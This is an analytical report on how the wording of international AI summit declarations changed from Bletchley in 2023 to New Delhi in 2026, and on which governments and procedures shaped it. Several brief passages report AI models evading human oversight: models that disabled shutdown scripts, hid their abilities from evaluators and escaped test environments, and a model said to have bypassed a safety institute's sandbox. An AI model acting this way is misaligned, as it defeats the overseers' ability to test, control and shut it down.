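The Bletchley negotiators cut wording that made AI systems the agent, a clause about systems that seek influence, but kept the warning of catastrophe. In the series as a whole, wording of this kind outlasted "catastrophic", which last appeared in November 2023. Six months later, the Seoul ministers still referred to models with a "propensity to evade human oversight".

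Seoul is a serious counterexample, because governments restored an idea that many of the same governments had just removed. It also shows that they can accept language about an AI system's behaviour. Their wording may have helped, because "evade" describes something an evaluator could observe in a test, while "seek" in the Bletchley draft describes a motive.

AI also remains the subject of many sentences about its benefits. In the New Delhi declaration, AI "holds the potential to uplift all sections of society". The declarations since Seoul no longer describe AI acting against people's wishes. References to severe risk disappeared at the same time, so the evidence does not show that either idea is more likely to be dropped than the other.

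### Monitoring and noting

The word counts fit the third pattern, in which promises to monitor become statements that take note of something. "Monitor" or "monitoring" appears three times in the G7 code, once in the Bletchley text, once in the Seoul annex and in no later summit text. "Note", as a verb or in "take note", does not appear in the code, but appears three times in the Bletchley text and eight times in the New Delhi text.

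The third pattern is the weakest of the four, because a fall in one word and a rise in another do not prove that one became the other. The only documented case is the Paris statement, where a draft promise of "clear monitoring" became a sentence that notes earlier commitments. In the New Delhi text, most uses of "note" refer to voluntary initiatives, and nothing in the known drafts suggests that anyone had proposed to monitor these. Hiroshima is evidence against the pattern, since the G7 promised monitoring tools and the OECD later built a reporting framework.

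### Market concentration

The fourth pattern, that market concentration changes independently of the other two terms, has the clearest support. Its column is empty until September 2024, when the other two terms were already weaker than they had been at Seoul. It then scores 2 in both the Compact and the Paris text. The Compact is the only text that scores above 0 in all three columns.

Negotiators softened the Bletchley wording on control, but they added a reference to market power to the Compact after its first draft and lengthened the principle containing it. The phrase "avoiding market concentration" is the same in the leaked draft and the adopted text from Paris. No available draft shows governments weakening the wording on market power or concentration once they had included it, though they did cut a separate sentence on concentrated data from the Compact.

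In the Compact, 193 governments accepted an explicit criticism of market power that the G7 had left out of its AI texts, which suggests that larger negotiations do not always produce weaker warnings. But market concentration never scores above 2, because neither text commits anyone to reducing it. In that respect it resembles "catastrophic" at Bletchley. Two texts are also very few to base a trend on, and by New Delhi the outcome was the same for all three terms.

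### Published analyses

Other writers agree that the summits came to focus less on danger, and differ mainly on when this happened and whether it was good. CEPA's *AI Summitry* also finds no use of "risk" or "safety" in the New Delhi declaration, and calls this the culmination of "a gradual shift". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a critical study of how AI industry leaders talk, finds an early hint of the change at Seoul, where "innovation" joined the agenda.

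Use of the word "risk" appears to have dropped suddenly between the Seoul and Paris texts, although a gradual shift is a reasonable account of the agenda. The Seoul ministers' statement has the highest combined score in the table and uses "risk" 12.4 times per thousand words, compared with 1.3 in the Paris text.

"Innovation" became more frequent between Bletchley and Seoul, while "risk" was still common, and did not become more frequent when "risk" almost vanished. It appears 1.8 times per thousand words at Bletchley, about 4.5 times in each of the two main Seoul texts, 3.8 times in Paris and 4.4 times in New Delhi. Jovan Kurbalija, whose analysis eTrade for all republished and CADE's *Paris AI Action Summit shifts focus to innovation, employment, and public good* summarised, writes that "safety" and "risk" gave way in Paris to "innovation", "governance" and the "public good". He is right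 that "safety" and "risk" declined there, but "innovation" did not rise.

Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, welcome the move away from safety rhetoric "focused on existential threats". That phrase describes the talk around Bletchley better than the Bletchley Declaration itself, which does not contain the word "existential". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* reports that the Compact's text grew vaguer as negotiators sought consensus. This is true of the passages on AI's effects, but not of those on market power and human oversight.

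Christodorescu and colleagues found the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration more specific and urgent than earlier international texts on AI. The series therefore began when alarm was unusually high, so part of the later decline may be a return to normal.

The studies with the most systematic methods do not cover summit declarations. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 American federal documents and, like the 0–4 scale, distinguished between mentioning a risk and treating it in detail. Most documents that mentioned one of its 24 types of risk gave it no more than a few sentences. For nearly every type, fewer than half met the study's standard for good coverage. Brief mentions were therefore common even in documents that no foreign government had to agree to.

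*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) examines 13 texts from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. It combines hand coding of six texts with a software search for recurring topics in all 13. It concludes that these bodies often share terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" but attach different values to them. This supports the first pattern and suggests that the surviving adjectives may conceal disagreement.

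The study also found that in the EU documents, which make up eight of the 13, emphasis moved from ethical principles towards risk management, compliance and enforcement, with a new focus on safety. This is the opposite of the trend at the summits. The EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither risk nor safety, although its own binding AI rules were organised around both.

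## Which governments and companies influenced the wording

Host governments had the clearest influence on these texts, mainly because they chose which subjects a draft would cover. The United States supplied wording for the G7 code in 2023. After its change of government in January 2025, it reportedly asked France to remove several subjects from the Paris statement. The wording on loss of control that China endorsed abroad is milder than what its own standards body publishes. No published account describes a company asking for a change to a declaration.

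The evidence is better for some actors than for others. A published position shows what a government wanted, but not that its diplomats asked for it. A leaked draft or a press report based on unnamed officials can show what the diplomats asked for. So can a participant's account, though participants may exaggerate their own role. Otherwise, influence can only be inferred from the wording.

| Actor | What it wanted | Best evidence | Did the texts move its way? |
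|---|---|---|---|
| UK, host in 2023 | Attention to misuse and loss of control | Published position, leaked draft | Partly |
| France, host in 2025 | Innovation and less concentration | Published position, leaked draft | Yes |
| India, host in 2026 | Access and adoption | Published position, participant's account | Mostly |
| United States, to January 2025 | Tests for specific dangers | Published text with matching wording | Yes, in the G7 code |
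| United States, since then | No mention of existential risk, the environment or the UN | Leak | Only partly in Paris, yes in New Delhi |
| China | Human control, a larger role for developing countries | Published position | Partly |
| EU | Room for its own AI law | Leak | Yes, at Bletchley |
| G77 | Access, capacity and limits on market power | Published position, inference | Yes, in the Compact |
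| UK, since 2025 | More on national security | Published position | Barely |
| AI companies | Light or voluntary rules, in most cases | Published positions | Often, but the cause is unclear |

### The hosts' agendas

A host government that writes the first draft can include its priorities before anyone objects. The UK planned the Bletchley summit around misuse and loss of control, South Korea added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and India emphasised the people who might benefit from AI.

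France's agenda is the best documented. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) describes a report by the French government's AI commission, whose leader also organised the summit. The commission largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype and instead emphasised concentrated power over AI, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures. The Paris statement touches on all three subjects and does not mention loss of control. Pouget wrote seven months before the summit, so he could not have inferred France's priorities from the statement.

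India's position was also public a year in advance. Hersey reported that at the Paris summit, Narendra Modi acknowledged that "some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans", but answered that only humans held the key to their future. He also called for open-source systems. The New Delhi declaration recommends open-source AI but does not mention the worry about superior machines. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* describes an event about how countries could adapt AI to their own needs. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told NBC that every country would want to "chart their own AI destiny", so India's aims were compatible with those of the United States, the most difficult participant.

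Hosts have less influence over the wording once other governments have read the draft. The UK's draft for Bletchley had stronger wording on control than the final declaration. India's declaration does not mention inclusivity, even though it was a theme of Modi's own speech.

### The United States before and after January 2025

The Biden administration's influence on specific wording is the best documented in the series. The White House published its list of dangers three months before the G7 adopted a close copy. Evidence this strong requires an earlier public text with the same unusual phrases, and no later case has one.

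Shortly before the Paris summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues observed in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that the incoming US administration's rhetoric was shifting from safety and social impact towards national security. They thought France would probably need to make security a core part of the agenda to keep the United States involved. The United States refused to endorse the Paris statement, which does not mention national security, but the reported US objections were to other subjects.

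Donald Trump had by then rescinded a Biden order that encouraged safety checks on AI, as DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) reports. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios later said that Vice President Vance had used his Paris speech to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios also told the New Delhi summit that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). These statements establish the administration's aims, but the evidence that it asked for particular cuts is weaker. That evidence consists of one newspaper report about Paris and the fact that the New Delhi text avoids the same subjects.

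The administration still treated powerful models as potentially dangerous. In May 2026 ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* described AI safety as "suddenly back on the bilateral agenda" with China, after Anthropic's Mythos model changed expectations of what frontier AI could do. In June Trump signed an order creating a classified process for designating certain frontier models. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the order also set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. The same month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on "AI Opportunity Partnership" supporting a pro-growth approach. The administration seems to have preferred to handle danger in private or with one rival at a time, and to use multilateral declarations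 to promote growth.

### China's own documents

China's published documents suggest that it is less likely to have opposed warnings about control than its absence from the Seoul texts might suggest. In July 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council to prioritise safety and human control of AI, according to AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). In October China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the UN to circulate the initiative. The letter is dated two days before the apparent final version of the Bletchley Declaration.

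The table compares the Initiative with four later documents. Three are versions of the *AI Safety Governance Framework* from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee: Version 1.0 (2024), the 2025 update and 3.0 (2026). The fourth is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Document | Kind | On control | On catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Diplomatic | AI "always remains under human control" | "Unpredictable risks" |
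| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Technical guidance | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | Help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons |
| Action plan, July 2025 | Diplomatic | "Controllability" | "Emergency response" to unspecified threats |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Technical guidance | A principle of "preventing loss of control" | Terrorists' access to weapons knowledge |
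| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Technical guidance | The same principle | A call to study shared norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) |

TC260's 2024 framework goes further than the clause on influence-seeking AI that negotiators cut from the UK's Bletchley draft. The framework, published ten months after Bletchley, describes AI that might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control. China may still have objected to the British clause, since TC260's experts don't negotiate declarations, but not because it refused to discuss the idea.

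(The English version of the 2024 framework also uses the words "loss of control" in a milder sense, for systems such as self-driving cars that fail after misuse or an attack. A search for the phrase would find that passage and miss the one about AI seizing control.)

The later frameworks are more practical. The 2025 version proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). In the 2026 version, TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators and broke out of test environments into real systems.

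China's diplomatic texts are much milder. The action plan from the July 2025 World AI Conference does not contain "loss of control" or "catastrophic". At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo, warned that AI might escape control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Expert warnings and agreed texts therefore differ even when China writes the text itself.

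The intended audience probably explains much of this difference. Sheehan and Singer think the 2025 framework is aimed mainly at Chinese regulators and developers. China released the framework at a domestic cybersecurity event, and a week later it promoted a plan at the UN for spreading AI through the economy. But the framework's audience isn't purely domestic, because both early versions came with official English translations and the 2026 version calls for international consensus on preventing loss of control.

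China's usual diplomatic vocabulary is also ambiguous. According to the Carnegie Endowment, when Chinese leaders called for "controllable" AI, the context for years suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control rather than technical safety. The phrase "under human control" is clearer, and President Xi Jinping used it again in July 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Unlike "loss of control", this phrase describes the outcome China wants rather than a failure.

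China's opposition to "technological monopolies" in the 2023 Initiative is weak evidence that China asked for the Compact's sentence on market power. In the 2026 framework, TC260 uses similar words for countries that exploit monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. This is mainly a complaint about foreign governments' trade policy rather than market concentration.

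### The European Union

The EU endorsed every G7 and summit text in the series, both those with detailed warnings and those with none, so its endorsement is weak evidence of its view of the risks. At Bletchley, the EU reportedly wanted an approach that matched its own AI Act, and the declaration allowed for one.

In Paris, European leaders spoke mainly about competition. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised less bureaucracy, and within hours the Commission said it was dropping its proposed AI Liability Directive, Hersey reported. Emmanuel Macron said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to DFRLab.

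However, the EU's own Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published five months after the Paris declaration, lists loss of control among four risks that need special attention, according to Zhang and colleagues. A government with its own rules has less reason to fight over a declaration, so EU officials may have seen little to gain by reopening the Paris text. This is an inference, because the member states' comments on the drafts are not public.

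### Developing countries and the G77

Many governments fear missing the benefits of AI more than they fear its dangers. The best recent evidence comes from the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking combines rich and poor countries, but more than 130 of the UN's 193 members belong to the G77, so the G77's priorities probably had a large effect on it.

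The adopted texts moved closer to these priorities. The clearest examples are the New Delhi declaration's emphasis on access and the Compact's phrase about market power, which the G77 probably supplied.

Governments that prefer to focus on building capacity can still acknowledge danger. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all endorsed the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley. But negotiators have limited time, and a government that sends two diplomats may reasonably focus on funding and training.

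Access to AI may also be too modest an aim. The UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to Tanner and colleagues. The panel attributed the divide between countries to differences in their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as in their access to it. China's position is awkward because it negotiates alongside the G77 but has far more computing power than any of the group's members.

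### The UK's move from safety to security

The UK changed government in July 2024, between the Seoul and Paris summits. In February 2025, the new government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

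The new name fits misuse better than loss of control, but the institute's work has remained broader than its name. The Straits Times reported that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed one of the institute's testing sandboxes, which restrict what a model can reach. Testing whether a model stays inside its sandbox is more relevant to loss of control than to misuse by criminals or spies.

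The New Delhi declaration also uses "security" in preference to "safety", but this is weak evidence of British influence because India had its own reasons for the wording and the United States preferred to talk about security too. The UK also did not get the attention to national security that it had asked for in Paris.

### What companies asked for

Companies' public statements mostly concern regulation and competition between countries. In Paris, an OpenAI executive described a contest between "democratic AI" and "autocratic AI", and the company said Europe would not get investment in AI infrastructure until it made its rules friendlier to innovation, according to Hersey. Both statements are documented attempts to influence governments, but neither is evidence that OpenAI tried to change the declaration's wording.

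Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said around the same time that AI's risks should be a central feature of the next summit, alongside its economic effects and democracies' lead in AI. The New Delhi declaration includes some general language about growth and jobs but omits the other two topics, so at least one leading company publicly asked for more attention to risk and did not get it.

Companies' positions on open models follow their products. Meta praised wider access when promoting its downloadable models, and Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect and modify open-weight models for defensive work, according to The Straits Times. The favourable references to open AI in the Paris and New Delhi texts suited these firms. They also suited France and India, which had supported open-source AI for their own reasons, so it is impossible to tell from the wording who persuaded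 whom.

Companies have access to leaders. At the G7's 2026 summit in Evian, for example, AI executives joined the leaders for a working lunch. The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, although officials had updated its reporting framework only weeks earlier, as Tanner and colleagues note. The omission could reflect the companies' preferences or just the French hosts' choices, and a lunch leaves no record of who suggested what.

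The strongest evidence of company influence is indirect. In the G7 code and again in the companies' text at Seoul, governments reused commitments that leading firms had already accepted, so a firm that accepts a rule early can influence later texts without lobbying on them.

### What campaigners asked for

The Future of Life Institute made its requests for Paris in Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025). It named loss of control as the chief global risk and wanted:

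- a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control was
- a live demonstration of dangerous abilities
- red lines on self-copying or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception
- laws to back the companies' voluntary Seoul commitments

The statement contains none of the red lines and no promise of legislation. The institute published these recommendations on 6 February, the day EU governments finished approving the text. But it had sent interim recommendations in November, so late publication can't fully explain the omissions.

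The digital-rights group ARTICLE 19 objected to the same statement for different reasons. Its *In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights* (2025) called the language on human rights "weak and generic". The group wanted AI governance to start from human rights, and it wanted more attention paid to how public bodies use AI in welfare, migration and policing. It also complained that high costs and opaque invitations kept civil society groups out while industry dominated the summit.

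In Paris these two groups had a good deal in common, though they are sometimes treated as rivals because one asks for warnings about the future and the other for protection now. Both wanted governments rather than companies to set the rules, and ARTICLE 19 contrasted the summit's tone with Bletchley's warning of "significant risks". Neither group got much of what it wanted, as the declaration left out catastrophe and its wording on rights was still not strong.

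### Does talk of catastrophe serve large companies?

The French AI commission suggested that talk of frontier risk helps justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI development in the hands of the firms that already dominate it. According to Pouget, its report objected to an American rule requiring computing providers to tell the US government when foreigners train powerful models. The commission saw the rule as a way to slow foreign competitors, enable economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget notes that the United States had also imposed reporting requirements on its own companies.

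The charge is plausible, because a large company can afford a safety team and a small one may not be able to. But a warning that benefits a company can still be true. Pouget replies that public and expert opinion both support caution, and that the EU's AI Act, which binds France, already covers misuse and loss of control. Rules can also exempt small firms. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 California law on catastrophic risk that requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. And not everyone who warns about catastrophe defends the incumbents. The Future of Life Institute, for example, also funds research on reducing the concentration of power in the AI industry.

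The adopted declarations give the charge little support. None proposes a licence or any other legal barrier to entry. If large companies had wanted warnings of catastrophe and been able to get them, the warnings should have lasted as the companies gained access to leaders. Instead, the warnings disappeared. ARTICLE 19 makes nearly the opposite charge, that the optimism in Paris matched the preferences of firms that had invested heavily in AI and would profit from its expansion. This charge fits the later declarations better, but it also infers influence from who benefits.

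### Testing the explanations

Four general explanations could account for the changes in wording. The table shows how well each fits five cases, including Seoul, where the wording on control became stronger.

| Case | New US government | Choice of host | Wider membership | Lower belief in the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley softens the wording on control, 2023 | No | No, the UK's draft was stronger | Yes, compared with the G7 | No clear sign |
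| Seoul ministers describe evasion of oversight, 2024 | No | Partly, the UK co-hosted | No, the group was about the same size | No |
| The Compact's passages on AI risk narrow, 2024 | No | Not applicable | Partly, though the text gained market power | No clear sign |
| Paris drops control and catastrophe, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Weakly | Partly, in France |
| New Delhi drops "risk" and "safety", 2026 | Partly | Yes | Weakly | No |

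The change of US government came too late to explain the first three cases. It could explain part of the fourth, because the promise of "clear monitoring" appeared in an early draft of the Paris text but was gone by 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office. But France had already moved away from frontier risk by July 2024. The change may have mattered more because American diplomats, who had supplied wording about dangerous models in 2023, stopped doing so and nobody else took over.

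Membership size alone does not seem to explain weaker warnings. The Compact, with 193 governments, has more warnings than either the Paris or the New Delhi text. The G7's 2025 statement on AI omitted the specific dangers listed in the G7's own code, although its membership had not changed. Wider membership could still help explain the weaker warnings in the Paris text, since France invited about 90 countries and the Seoul summit had involved about 30, according to Dennis and colleagues.

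A loss of belief in the danger cannot explain why Chinese and EU officials left the word "risk" out of the text that China and the EU endorsed in New Delhi. Before then, in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, China's new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang and colleagues report. The EU put loss of control in its code that July, and TC260 made preventing it a principle in September. Some evidence does suggest lower belief in the risk. Anne Bouverot called catastrophic risks "science fiction", and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese think tank with links to the state ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon.

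The choice of host explains the wording adopted in Paris and New Delhi best and the wording adopted at Bletchley worst. Hosts seem better able to keep a subject out of a declaration than to get strong wording into it, probably because an omission leaves other governments no sentence to object to. The next summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, will test this. Switzerland wants to emphasise participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Speaking for about forty countries in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions as threats. If hosts matter as much as they seemed to at the last two summits, the Geneva text will mention some of those threats, but it will mention loss of control only if another government insists.

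## How negotiating procedure affects the wording

Consensus lets the most reluctant government decide how strong each sentence can be, and tight deadlines make it easier to delete a disputed phrase than to rewrite it. These constraints limit how strong a declaration can be, but they don't explain why some declarations were weaker than wording the same governments had already accepted.

### The host's first draft

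A government that wants to revise an earlier UN General Assembly resolution has to start from the old text and mark every change, according to *Guidelines for United Nations Resolutions* (2020), a handbook from the UN's training institute, UNITAR. If a government deletes a warning, it must therefore show the deletion to the governments it is asking to approve the new text.

Each AI summit declaration has been a new text, usually drafted by a new host, so India could leave out the Paris phrase about market concentration without proposing a deletion. An omission needs no consent unless someone notices and objects. A government that wanted the phrase back would have had to propose an addition, which requires everyone's consent.

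The host also decides when outsiders see the text. On 20 February 2026 India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "huge consensus" on the New Delhi declaration but declined to say what was in it, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. TIME reported that he planned to publish the text and the list of signatories together, so campaigners could read the text only after governments had signed it.

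### Consensus and the most reluctant government

Consensus means that nobody objects, which is a lower bar than everyone agreeing. The mathematicians van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, model it as a choice between supporting a proposal, standing aside and vetoing it. In their model, a government that does not support a proposal vetoes it only if

G > βL

where G is what it gains now by blocking, L is the future cooperation it would lose, and β is the weight it gives to the future. A government that dislikes a text may therefore let it pass, and the public record will look the same as if it had liked it.

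When every government must agree, a text can be no stronger than the least willing government will accept, however many others want more. Political scientists call a similar idea the law of the least ambitious program. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, credit it to Arild Underdal, who later added that only "pivotal" governments, those an agreement needs, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, took effect without the United States.

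In an invented example, five governments will each accept any wording up to a maximum strength. Their limits are 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, where 1 is a vague mention of "challenges" and 4 is a firm promise to act. (These numbers are unrelated to the 0–4 scores for the real texts.)

| Who endorses | Their limits | Strongest wording they can all accept |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 | 1 |
| All but the most reluctant | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 2 |
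| The three keenest | 4, 3, 3 | 3 |
| The keenest alone | 4 | 4 |

If all five governments endorse the text, its strength is 1, although the median government would have accepted 3. A host that wants a stronger text has to accept fewer endorsements.

The example leaves out the possibility that the host does not want the strongest wording available. If the host drafts nothing on a subject and nobody asks for an addition, the result is 0, even though all five would have accepted 1. This is close to what happened in Paris, where most of the Bletchley countries endorsed a text with no warning of catastrophe.

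A government may also refuse a text because it is too weak. If the government that wants the strongest wording rejects anything below a strength of 2, no wording can satisfy all five, because the most reluctant government won't accept a 2. British ministers gave this kind of reason in Paris, complaining that the statement did too little on national security. The Wire reported that the prime minister's office said at the time only that it had not been able to agree on all parts of the declaration.

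### Which declarations fit the example

Summit participants who want to go further than the main text can agree on a side text among themselves without delaying the main one. Diplomats sometimes call these side texts "gift baskets", and the United States introduced the practice for the nuclear security summits of the 2010s. The closest example from the AI summits is the statement on safety testing that a smaller group, without China or India, backed at Bletchley.

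If China was the most reluctant participant at Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement may have stronger wording because China did not endorse it. But China did not endorse the Seoul leaders' declaration either, and that text is vaguer. A narrower group may therefore make stronger wording possible without guaranteeing it.

The New Delhi declaration has the most endorsers of any summit text and the fewest warnings. India had settled the wording by 10 February and was still collecting signatures two weeks later, so the last governments to join cannot have weakened the text. They may have joined because it was already weak. India may still have weakened it earlier for a government it considered pivotal, such as the United States.

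The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest exception, because negotiators kept "catastrophic" even though the 28 countries included China, India and Saudi Arabia. Perhaps none of them minded the word, or perhaps they minded it less because the sentence didn't commit them to anything. If the second explanation is right, what a government will accept depends on the whole sentence and not just on its most alarming word. The negotiators also cut the clause about AI systems that seek influence, so at least one participant was more reluctant to accept that idea than the mention of catastrophe.

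Hovi and Sprinz note that the law of the least ambitious program works only if proposals can be ranked from less to more ambitious. The Global Digital Compact, to which negotiators added a criticism of market power, does not fit a single scale either. It is hard to say whether a text that warns about market power is more or less ambitious than one that warns about catastrophe. A government that is reluctant about one subject may be the keenest about another, and a wider membership brings in more reluctance and more enthusiasm.

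When a decision must be unanimous, a government can also gain by exaggerating its reluctance. *New study reveals why unanimity rule causes conflict and delays*, from the Finnish business school Hanken, gives the example of Turkey, which won concessions from Finland and Sweden before it let them join NATO. This tactic should work less well at an AI summit, where the host can publish the declaration without the objector's support, as France did in 2025.

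### Silence procedures and short deadlines

A silence procedure makes objecting harder because a lone objector risks being blamed for the delay. It also removes the need for a meeting, which is why the General Assembly adopted it for its decisions in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, as its president explained to delegations (Muhammad-Bande, 2020).

In theory, the silence procedure favours whoever wrote the text, because a government that objects may be isolated. Governments nevertheless broke silence on the Compact twice, and several objected at once each time, so none was isolated. The procedure did protect passages that nobody disputed, such as the principle on market power.

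Short deadlines probably also weaken wording. If two governments disagree about a phrase the night before a deadline, they can quickly agree to delete it, whereas new wording may need approval from both capitals. Other bodies can postpone a decision. In a study of Antarctic Treaty meetings, van Elteren and Kleshnina found that governments that did not adopt a new proposal more often deferred it or agreed to it informally than recorded a failure to agree. A summit cannot easily defer a paragraph, because leaders arrive on a fixed date and the next summit usually has another host.

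At Bletchley, where the known changes took nine days at most, negotiators mainly swapped one word for another or cut a clause, as one would expect under time pressure. But the Compact's passages on AI risk became narrower even though its negotiators had nearly six months, so time pressure cannot fully explain the changes in wording.

### Agreed language and ambiguity

Negotiators like to reuse wording that governments have already adopted, because anyone who objects has to explain what has changed. Records from Antarctic Treaty meetings suggest how much easier it is to build on an existing agreement. Governments submitted 1,595 working papers to these meetings after 1991. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 of them that proposed either to amend an existing arrangement or to create a new one. Governments adopted 80% of the amendments at the meeting where they were submitted, but only 38%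 of the proposals for new arrangements. In 2025, for example, they approved a revised management plan for one emperor penguin colony while still disagreeing about special protection for the species.

The comparison with AI declarations is loose. An update to a management plan may be uncontroversial for reasons unrelated to its age, and many Antarctic measures have practical effects that declarations lack.

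The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when governments fail to agree. Hovi and Sprinz point out that if a rule stays in force until everyone agrees to remove it, the government that likes it least can block its adoption, but once it is adopted, the government that likes it most can block its removal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, none could lift them alone. Nothing similar protects a phrase in a summit declaration. The Bletchley Declaration still exists, but its supporters could not use a veto to make France or India repeat its wording.

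Agreed language can therefore help a negotiator restore a warning, but it isn't enough by itself. It can also weaken a text, as when the Paris drafters went back to Seoul's verb "note".

Ambiguous wording can help two governments agree on a sentence that they may want to mean different things. Davies, in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, quotes Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, who said that "sustainable" and "inclusive" mean nothing in the Paris statement without a shared understanding of them. She also thought that when so many countries draft a text, looking for the "smallest common denominator" often produces platitudes.

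Deliberate vagueness is hard to prove from a finished text. The phrase "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration is a likely example, but the ministers at Seoul may have left "severe" undefined because their work was unfinished.

Climate negotiators, at least, have argued openly about such differences. In 1995, delegates and scientists spent two days debating whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable" or "discernible", according to the climate scientist Michael Mann's account in *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports*. They chose "discernible", which means that scientists can detect the influence, even if it is not large.

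### How the EU approves a declaration in advance

Many governments have to consult their capitals before they endorse a text, and the EU's procedure is the best documented. It stems from a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which confirmed that the Council, where member states' governments sit, has a say over non-binding texts negotiated for the EU. In 2017 officials from the EU institutions agreed on the administrative steps, according to the Council's *Follow up to Judgment in Case C-660/13* (2017).

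For the Paris statement, the Council of the EU recorded these steps:

1. On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told the Council that it intended to take part in the summit and endorse its statements.
2. On 2 December ministers authorised it to negotiate, at a meeting on employment and social policy.
3. In January national officials commented on drafts.
4. In early February member states' ambassadors put the final version to a written yes-or-no vote.

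Governments could influence the wording only in the third step. After that, a dissatisfied government could vote no or attach a statement. Italy voted yes but attached a statement about the Public Interest AI Platform. The Council of the European Union included the statement in its minutes but did not change the declaration.

The Commission's first notice for New Delhi came only about a month before the summit, compared with twelve weeks for Paris. The Council of the EU put the final text on the ambassadors' agenda for 18 February, when the summit had already begun.

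This procedure makes late changes risky for a host. If France had accepted a new paragraph on national security in the last few days, for example, the Commission might have had to consult 27 governments again or endorse text those governments had not seen. Deletions carry the same risk in principle, but officials are less likely to worry about them than about a new commitment.

However, the wording can still change slightly after EU governments vote to approve it. The version they approved for Paris apparently contained a sentence on mapping AI governance that leaders did not adopt. This case does not show whether larger changes are possible.

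### How governments edit climate summaries

At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, scientists draft a summary of each report for policymakers, governments comment in writing, and the scientists revise it. Scientists and government delegates then meet to edit the text together, and the delegates approve it sentence by sentence, by consensus. One such session, in Copenhagen in 2014, lasted six days and had about 450 attendees, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 October* (2014). *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) explains that the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence.

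*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) examined the effect of this process by comparing the drafts of eight summaries with the final versions. All eight grew, by between 17% and 53%. Politically sensitive passages often grew the most.

| Passage in the IPCC's fifth assessment | Words in draft | Words in final version | Change |
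|---|---|---|---|
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the climate convention's objective, in the synthesis report | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

Governments also could not agree on three figures and ten further panels that sorted countries' emissions by region or income, so these were removed. Passages that bear on which countries should act therefore lost more than those on how the climate behaves. But such passages were not always cut, and a box on the convention's objective in another summary grew by a third after long discussion.

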